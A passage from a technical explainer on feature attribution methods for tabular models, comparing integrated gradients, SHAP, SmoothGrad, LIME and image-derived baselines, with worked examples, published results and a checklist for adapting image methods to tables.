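5. **Train models on the same data.** Keep the architecture and training procedure fixed, and repeat with different samples and seeds.
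6. **Add controls.** Include random scores and a damaged version of each attribution.

The fourth step matters because the correct answers can change even if a method's output does not. In the earlier example of a model that computes f = x₁, a method that always returns (1, 0) has no error by the marginal standard, but its error by the conditional standard grows with the correlation.

Keeping the function fixed does not keep the prediction task equally difficult. The variance of a weighted sum of standardised features with a common correlation ρ is

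Σwᵢ² + ρ · [ (Σwᵢ)² − Σwᵢ² ]

If the features have unit variance and every pair has correlation ρ, weights of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 give the signal a variance of 30 + 70ρ, which rises from 30 at zero correlation to 99.3 at a correlation of 0.99. If the noise in the target stays fixed, the ratio of signal variance to noise variance more than triples. The model could then learn the target more easily, which could hide a problem with the attributions. Selbæk and Hammer rescale the signal to a fixed variance. Increasing the noise variance in proportion to the signal variance also keeps the ratio constant, without changing the weights. In a classification task, the class proportions should also stay the same as the correlation changes.

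Errors in step 3 come from the attribution method, because the function is known exactly. If errors appear only with the trained models in step 5, the next check is whether those models match the function on both real and masked rows. If the models match it only on real rows, a marginal attribution may describe the model correctly even though it disagrees with the function that generated the data.

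A test table in which every pair of columns has the same correlation is easy to control but unlike most real tables. Once the basic comparison works, the researcher can try separate groups of correlated columns, a total alongside the columns that add up to it, or columns with the same covariance matrix as the table they plan to analyse.

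## Using methods designed for images on tabular models

Researchers developed many attribution methods for image classifiers, and standard software now runs them on any neural network. Most run on tabular data without an error message, even when one of their steps only makes sense for images.

### What image methods assume

| Assumption | Methods that rely on it | What happens in a table | Possible substitute |
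|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring features are related | Blurred baselines, Grad-CAM, LIME's image patches | Neighbours depend on the column order | Groups of correlated columns |
| Zero means that nothing is there | Black baselines, input times gradient | Zero may be an extreme value, an average or a category | The average row or a sample of real rows |
| All features share one scale | SmoothGrad | The same noise is tiny in one column and huge in another | Noise in proportion to each column's spread |
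| None of these | Plain gradients | Slopes still depend on the columns' units | Standardised columns |

A blurred baseline replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. Suppose an analyst blurs the row of the earlier loan applicant, whose income is 1, job years 2 and debt 1. The filter gives a weight of ½ to the value itself and ¼ to each neighbour, and rescales the weights at the edges. In that column order, the baseline for income is (½ · 1 + ¼ · 2)/¾ = 1.33, so income scores 2 · (1 − 1.33) = −0.67. If debt comes before job years, the baseline for income is 1 and its score is 0, even though the applicant and the model are the same.

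Grad-CAM depends on how the network is built as well as how the data is arranged. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a set of small grids, each recording where in the picture some pattern appears. Grad-CAM weights each grid by how strongly the class score responds to it, adds the grids together and keeps the positive values as a heatmap. An ordinary network for tables does not produce the grids that Grad-CAM needs.

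LIME can run on tables, but it usually changes columns individually. Removing an image patch takes out many correlated pixels together, an advantage that carries over to tables only if the analyst groups correlated columns first.

The meaning of zero varies from column to column. Haug and colleagues give the example of a column that codes four categories as 0, 1, 2 and 3, where 0 stands for one of the categories. In a standardised column, zero is the average.

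SmoothGrad's noise raises a similar problem. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 moderately disturbs a pixel between 0 and 1. In a table, the same noise leaves an income of 40,000 dollars practically unchanged but turns a yes-or-no column into values such as 0.3. Standardising the columns corrects the difference in scale, but the noise still gives yes-or-no columns values that mean neither yes nor no.

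Plain gradients don't require neighbours, a neutral value or noise. But converting income from euros to cents divides its gradient by 100, which can change how the features rank. Gradients are also useless for tree ensembles, because their output changes in steps and is flat in between.

### Six baselines on five tables

Haug and colleagues classified seven baselines by whether they are the same for every input and whether they involve randomness, and tested six.

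| Baseline | Same for every input? | Random? | Result on tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, such as zero | Yes | No | Good |
| Expectation (a sample of training rows) | Yes | Yes | Good |
| Neutral (a point on the model's decision boundary) | Yes | No | Not tested |
| Blurred | No | Yes | Good |
| Gaussian (the input plus normal noise) | No | Yes | Good |
| Uniform (random values from each column's range) | No | Yes | Poor |
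| Maximum distance (the observation furthest from the input) | No | No | Poor |

The researchers combined each baseline with integrated gradients, Kernel SHAP, DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP. DeepLIFT compares the activations inside a network with those for the baseline, and Deep SHAP builds on it to estimate Shapley values. The five tables had between 11 and 561 columns and included the activity and fraud tables described earlier. The researchers replaced the top-ranked features with random noise and measured how much the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell. They used networks with one hidden layer because deeper ones tend to suppress noise in their inputs. For Kernel SHAP, they explained a support vector machine instead of a network.

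Since the columns have no natural neighbours, they computed the blurred baseline for 1,000 random column orders and averaged the results. It performed almost identically to the constant baseline. Haug and colleagues explain that blurring makes the values in a row more alike, so a strong blur approaches a constant. The averaging points to a more specific reason. Over many orders, a column's neighbours are a random selection of the other columns, so the averaged baseline is roughly

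x′ᵢ = w · xᵢ + (1 − w) · m

where w is the weight that the filter keeps on the feature itself and m is the mean of the other values in the row. In a standardised table, m is often close to 0. For a linear model, every score is then 1 − w times its score with a zero baseline, so the ranking is the same. The two baselines would differ more in a table where many columns rise and fall together, because m could then be far from 0.

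The uniform and maximum-distance baselines often did no better than a random ranking, although an earlier image study by Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee had found uniform baselines competitive. Haug and colleagues suggest that uniform values may fall outside the distribution of a table, but they did not measure this. Being off-distribution cannot be the whole explanation, because Kavak and Wachinger got their best image results with noise baselines, which are also off-distribution.

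The distribution of values in each column may matter more. Suppose payments follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 100 dollars. The largest of 10,000 payments will typically be near 980 dollars, so baselines drawn uniformly from this range average about 490 dollars, and fewer than 1% of real payments are that large. Pixel values are spread more evenly across their range, so a uniform baseline distorts them less.

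Closeness to the data also does not easily explain the Gaussian baseline's good result. This baseline is the input being explained plus random noise, so it does not follow the distribution of the table. For a linear model, each feature's score is the negative of its weight times the noise, so averaging over many draws would bring every score toward zero. With few draws, the ranking depends on the sizes of the weights and on chance.

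All the baselines did equally well on the fraud table, where most columns are uncorrelated. Haug and colleagues advise caution about their own result, and 99.8% of the table's rows belong to one class, so it is weak evidence that baselines matter only when features are correlated.

### Are image baselines off-distribution in tables?

Hameed and colleagues argue that baselines from image processing are inappropriate for tables and produce off-distribution rows. This criticism is fair for the uniform baseline, which draws every column separately and ignores the shape of its distribution. The criticism is weaker for the blurred baseline as Haug and colleagues used it. If m is close to 0, that baseline is a shrunken copy of the real row, and its squared Mahalanobis distance is only w² times the original. For jointly normal features, the baseline is then more typical than the row itself. The maximum-distance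 baseline, as Haug and colleagues describe it, is an actual observation, so it may be an outlier but is not an impossible row.

Hameed and colleagues also write that the earlier experiments masked features only with Gaussian blur in the removal test, but Haug and colleagues describe this masking as random noise and use blur only as a baseline. The broader objection still holds, because a single kind of masking may favour some baselines.

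### Scores and the effect of changing a feature

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) compares tables and images more directly. It examines whether an attribution can show how the output changes when a feature changes slightly, which a rejected loan applicant might want to know.

The theory covers methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP with marginal replacement have both properties.

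Consider a model with one feature, f(x) = x² − x, and an input of 1. The baseline values are uniform between −1.5 and 1.5, so x² averages 0.75 and x averages 0. Completeness fixes the score at

f(1) − average of f = 0 − 0.75 = −0.75

But the slope at x = 1 is 2 · 1 − 1 = 1, so raising the feature slightly raises the output. The negative score is correct as a comparison with the baseline, but it would mislead someone deciding whether to raise or lower the feature. If the model is ax² − x and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the score and the slope have opposite signs 31% of the time.

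The general proof extends this idea. A flexible network can behave in any way near the input and then bend elsewhere, so that its average over the baseline gives whatever score one likes. Two models can therefore have the same score even though the output rises with the feature in one and falls in the other. For any test that uses only the score,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity and specificity are the test's worst-case chances of recognising each of the two behaviours. A coin flip achieves equality. The proof works for independent features as well as correlated ones, and it concerns the worst case over all models that a network could represent. It does not show how often trained networks cause this problem.

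### Five tables and three image collections

To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks with different seeds on each of eight datasets. The tables covered wine origin, credit approval, chess positions, proteins in *E. coli* and the age of abalone. The image collections were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They used the attributions for two tasks:

- **Recourse.** Decide whether raising a feature by up to 10% of its range gives a higher average output than lowering it by up to 10%.
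- **Spurious features.** Decide whether changing a feature makes the output vary more than it does in 80% of a comparison sample.

For each network, the researchers explained 20 test inputs. To find the right answers, they ran the model on 20 copies of an input that differed only in the feature of interest. For images, they tested a sample of ten pixels. They then tried 40 thresholds for the score that counted as a "yes" and compared the results with random guessing.

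SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME often did much better than chance on tables, though not on every dataset and task. On images, every method performed close to chance.

SHAP and integrated gradients did poorly partly because the recourse test treats a positive score as a reason to raise the feature. For a linear model with weight β, integrated gradients gives β · (x − x′), where x′ is the baseline. If the baseline is the mean, x − x′ is negative for about half the inputs, so the score has the wrong sign about half the time. If the baseline is the column's minimum, x − x′ is never negative and the sign is always right. This may be why Bilodeau and colleagues generally got better results with the minimum than with zero, which was the mean of their standardised columns. Dividing the score by x − x′ would recover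 the slope of a linear model exactly. The experiment is still a useful warning, because people do read a positive score as advice to raise a feature.

### Why the tables were easier

Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks learned simpler functions on the tables, which would make slopes a better guide to small changes. They do not suggest weaker correlation as the reason. Their experiment could not separate the two explanations, because much else differed:

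- **Model.** They used small fully connected networks for tables and convolutional networks for images.
- **Number of features.** Most of the tables had roughly ten columns, while the pictures had hundreds or thousands of features.
- **SHAP procedure.** On tables, SHAP masked sets of columns, using 100 background rows and 500 sets. On images, it blocked out groups of pixels, although the right answers concerned single pixels.
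- **Noise.** SmoothGrad and LIME used noise with a variance of 0.1, or a standard deviation of 0.32. That is about a third of a standard deviation for a standardised column. For a pixel between 0 and 1, whose standard deviation cannot exceed 0.5, it is at least 63% of one.
- **Size of the effect.** Changing one column in ten can alter a prediction considerably, while changing one pixel usually has almost no effect.

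The tables were not all weakly correlated either, as the abalone measurements show.

The result for gradients on images is surprising, because Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that gradients can detect sensitivity to a small enough change. When they tried very small changes, the output did not change within the computer's precision, so rounding may have obscured the right answers for pixels with tiny effects. To isolate the effect of correlation, a comparison would have to use the same kind of network and the same number of features throughout.

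For a single column, there is a simpler way to answer both questions, which is to change the value and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues show that n random changes detect an effect with a probability of

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where δ is the largest change to the feature, ε is the smallest effect worth detecting, and L is the steepest slope the model can have. If ε is a tenth of Lδ, 20 evaluations detect the effect 99% of the time. The cost rises quickly when several features change together. In the researchers' example of a ten-pixel watermark, detecting a small effect more than 90% of the time takes about 20,000 evaluations. This procedure describes the function, including its behaviour on rows that could not occur.

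### Scaling and encoding

Poorly prepared columns can make attributions inaccurate even when the columns are independent. Koenen and Wright (2024) studied this in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, using simulations that predate the recent methods below. They trained networks on tables with 12 independent features of equal strength and known effects. For each feature, they measured the correlation between its attributions and its true effects over 1,000 test rows, and repeated each simulation 200 times.

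The experiments left the numerical columns unscaled, standardised them, or divided them by their largest absolute value. Standardising gave the most accurate attributions. With the other two options, methods that use a zero baseline became less accurate and less stable as the effects became more complex. Using the mean of each column as the baseline largely corrected this for integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Input times gradient has no adjustable baseline, so it remained unreliable for curved effects.

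Coding categories as whole numbers caused the same problem as leaving numerical columns uncentred. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives the category coded 0 a score of zero, whatever that category's effect on the prediction. One-hot encoding worked better in the simulations, although it creates the exact relationships between columns described earlier.

Gradients and SmoothGrad did not track the true effects however the data were prepared, and for categorical features their correlation with the true effects was sometimes negative. This is unsurprising for a linear effect, because the gradient measures the slope, which is the same in every row, while the feature's contribution varies. Koenen and Wright got nearly the opposite result in a different test. They generated 20 features, only half of which affected the target, and checked whether the ten highest absolute scores in each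 row belonged to that half. Gradients were almost perfect for linear effects and for categorical features. SmoothGrad also did well on numerical features but not on categorical ones, probably because its noise was too strong for them. For curved effects and large samples, methods that estimate Shapley values were the most reliable.

### Integrated gradients rebuilt for tables

More recent work tries to remove the image assumptions from the method itself. In a table, the straight path of integrated gradients may cross values between categories, as well as the unrealistic rows discussed earlier. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, replace this path with a gradual narrowing of what the model knows about each feature. Their method, Reveal-IG, works as follows on a table:

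1. Start with all the values that occur in each column of the training data, weighted by how often they occur.
2. Gradually give more weight to values close to the one being explained.
3. At each step, draw every column separately and average the model's output over the resulting rows.
4. Divide the changes in the average output among the features whose weights changed.

The weight of a candidate value z is proportional to its frequency times

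exp(−(z − xᵢ)² / τᵢ)

When τᵢ is large, all the column's values get almost equal weight. As τᵢ shrinks, the weight concentrates on values near xᵢ. Because every value comes from the data, a categorical column never holds a number between two categories. The method needs only the model's outputs, so it can also explain tree ensembles.

Murphy and Shrestha tested the method on networks trained on three tables. To check the signs of the scores, they revealed features from the most positive score to the most negative, then in the reverse order, and subtracted the area under the second prediction curve from the area under the first. A larger difference is better, because revealing the features with positive contributions first should raise the prediction early.

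| Method | Bike rentals | California housing | Wine quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.098 | 0.017 | −0.587 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.131 | −0.393 | −0.660 |
| LIME | 0.082 | −0.677 | −0.657 |
| Expected gradients | 0.636 | 2.125 | 1.116 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.819 | 2.229 | 1.371 |
| Reveal-IG | 0.973 | 2.183 | 1.438 |
| Kernel SHAP | 1.010 | 2.348 | 1.505 |

Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did worst here, although they had been the best methods on tables in the experiments of Bilodeau and colleagues. Those experiments concerned the model's slope, whereas this study concerned the effect of revealing a feature. In a linear model, that effect is the feature's weight times its value minus the baseline, so the slope alone gives the wrong sign whenever the value is below the baseline. SmoothGrad could still identify influential columns when sign was ignored. When Murphy and Shrestha replaced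 the top fifth of the features in the California table, SmoothGrad's ranking produced the largest change in the prediction, 1.399 compared with 1.074 for Reveal-IG.

Reveal-IG had a large lead on photographs, but Kernel SHAP was slightly ahead on all three tables. In a similar test on ImageNet that used only positive scores, Reveal-IG scored 0.234 with one classifier, and the next best method scored 0.104. Reveal-IG's main advantage on tables was stability, meaning that its scores changed less than Kernel SHAP's when the input changed slightly. For wine quality, the largest relative change was 2.2 for Reveal-IG and 3.9 for Kernel SHAP.

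This stability requires much more computing time. One explanation for the bike table took about 1.5 seconds, compared with 1–3 milliseconds for integrated gradients, Kernel SHAP or LIME. Because the method draws each column separately, its early steps contain the same unrealistic rows as marginal replacement. The experiments treated every column as a number, so they did not test the method's potential for categorical columns.

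### Oblique projections on tables and images

*NObSP* (Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez, 2026) produces a curve for each feature instead of a single score. It records the activations in the network's last hidden layer on inputs where only that feature keeps its value and the rest are zero, and again on inputs where that feature is zero and the rest keep their values. An oblique projection then separates the feature's part of the predictions from the part that the other features can account for. An ordinary projection would count any overlap between the two sets of activations twice.

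One study compared each feature's average absolute attribution with the change in the prediction when the feature moved to its baseline. Across nine tables, the average rank correlation was 0.98 for integrated gradients, 0.90 for Kernel SHAP and 0.89 for NObSP. Integrated gradients was best or tied on every table. The test suits integrated gradients unusually well because both use the mean as the baseline. For a linear model, the integrated gradients score equals the change the test measures.

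NObSP did better at recovering known curves. In a simulation, the target was

y = |x₁| + x₂³ + e^(x₃) + sin(2x₄) + noise

and a fifth feature had no effect. The average R² between the recovered and true curves was 0.989 for NObSP, 0.966 for Kernel SHAP and 0.922 for integrated gradients. However, NObSP's curves accounted for only 97.5% of the variation in the network's output, while the other two methods accounted for all of it. NObSP leaves out interactions, and the true function has none, so it may have discarded mistakes that the network had learned. The curves would then describe the data better and the network slightly worse.

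Caicedo and colleagues present NObSP as suitable for correlated features, but the overlap it corrects is between activations inside the network. It obtains those activations by setting all features but one to zero, which creates off-distribution inputs when the features are strongly correlated. The method would need testing at several known levels of correlation before an analyst could rely on it for such data.

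The image version of NObSP treats the grids of the last convolutional layer as features and combines them into a heatmap, much as Grad-CAM does. Caicedo and colleagues covered patches of each image in order of their scores and measured the fall in the network's confidence. Over 12 combinations of network and dataset, Grad-CAM averaged 0.614 and NObSP 0.600, where higher is better. The image and table results use different features and different measures, so they do not show which kind of data is easier.

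Caicedo and colleagues chose patches because all the heatmap methods had scored near zero when tested on single pixels. This supports the suspicion that using single pixels contributed to the near-chance results that Bilodeau and colleagues found.

### Arranging a table as a picture

Another approach keeps the image network and arranges the table's columns as an image. Earlier methods such as DeepInsight fixed each column's position before training. *Vision-based Deep Learning Analysis of Unordered Biomedical Tabular Datasets* (Mostafa, Massoud and colleagues, 2026) introduces Dynomap, which learns the positions while it trains the convolutional network. Dynomap draws each feature as a blurred spot on a two-dimensional map, and the feature's value sets the spot's brightness.

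Dynomap and TabM, a recent neural network for tables, were about equally accurate at detecting cancer from RNA in blood (93.0% against 92.9%), but Dynomap was more accurate at identifying the type of cancer (80.7% against 78.6%). It was also more accurate at identifying subtypes of breast cancer (91.9% against 89.6%), but slightly less accurate at identifying types of mouse cell (97.6% against 97.8%). Learning a layout can therefore help prediction, but it is not consistently better than treating the columns as unordered.

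Mostafa and colleagues used integrated gradients to find the genes behind the predictions. Genes with high scores for the same disease tended to lie close together on the map, more so than in shuffled layouts. The researchers take this as a sign of meaningful biological structure, but the design of the map would produce some clustering by itself. In a simple version, the brightness at point p is

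I(p) = Σⱼ xⱼ · K(p − cⱼ)

where cⱼ is the position of feature j and K is the shape of the spot. The slope for that feature is then

∂f/∂xⱼ = Σₚ ∂f/∂I(p) · K(p − cⱼ)

Two features in the same position have identical slopes, because the network receives only the sum of their values. Features that are close together will have similar slopes whether or not they are biologically related. Sharing a position stops the network from dividing weight arbitrarily between near-copies, but it also gives unrelated columns equal slopes without good reason.

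The scores also changed with the choice of genes. When the researchers reduced the input from 4,000 genes to a panel of 622, accuracy in predicting cancer type rose from 80.7% to 92.0%, and different genes received the highest scores. Some change was unavoidable, since a gene outside the panel cannot receive a score. Retraining on the same genes with new random seeds would show how much of the remaining change is due to chance.

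Blurring, image patches and Grad-CAM can all be applied to such a map because its neighbouring positions are meaningful. But the neighbourhoods are specific to one trained model and one prediction task, and a bright area may cover dozens of columns. Computing the attribution for the original columns, as Mostafa and colleagues did for genes, avoids having to guess which columns a bright area represents.

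### A checklist for transferring a method

1. Decide whether the scores should describe a slope or a contribution. For the direction of a small change, use a slope or rerun the model with a changed value. For a comparison with an average case, use a method that multiplies slopes by distances from a baseline, or Shapley values.
2. Find every step that uses neighbouring features. Reorder the columns, restore the original order just before the model reads them, and compute the scores again. If they change by more than sampling error, the method depends on the column order.
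3. Replace image patches with groups of columns, such as strongly correlated measurements or all the one-hot columns from one category.
4. Write down what the baseline value means in each column. If zero is a category or an extreme value, use the average row or a sample of real rows, and check whether the ranking survives a change of baseline.
5. Change the units of one column and convert them back before the model reads it. Contributions should stay the same. Slopes will change by a known factor, and any other change reveals a step that depends on scale.
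6. Inspect the rows that the method creates. Look for values between categories, broken totals and combinations that a classifier can easily tell from real rows.
7. Test the method on a simulated table with the same column types and similar correlations, using a function with a known answer. Include integrated gradients from the mean and Kernel SHAP in the comparison, since both often matched or beat newer methods on tables.
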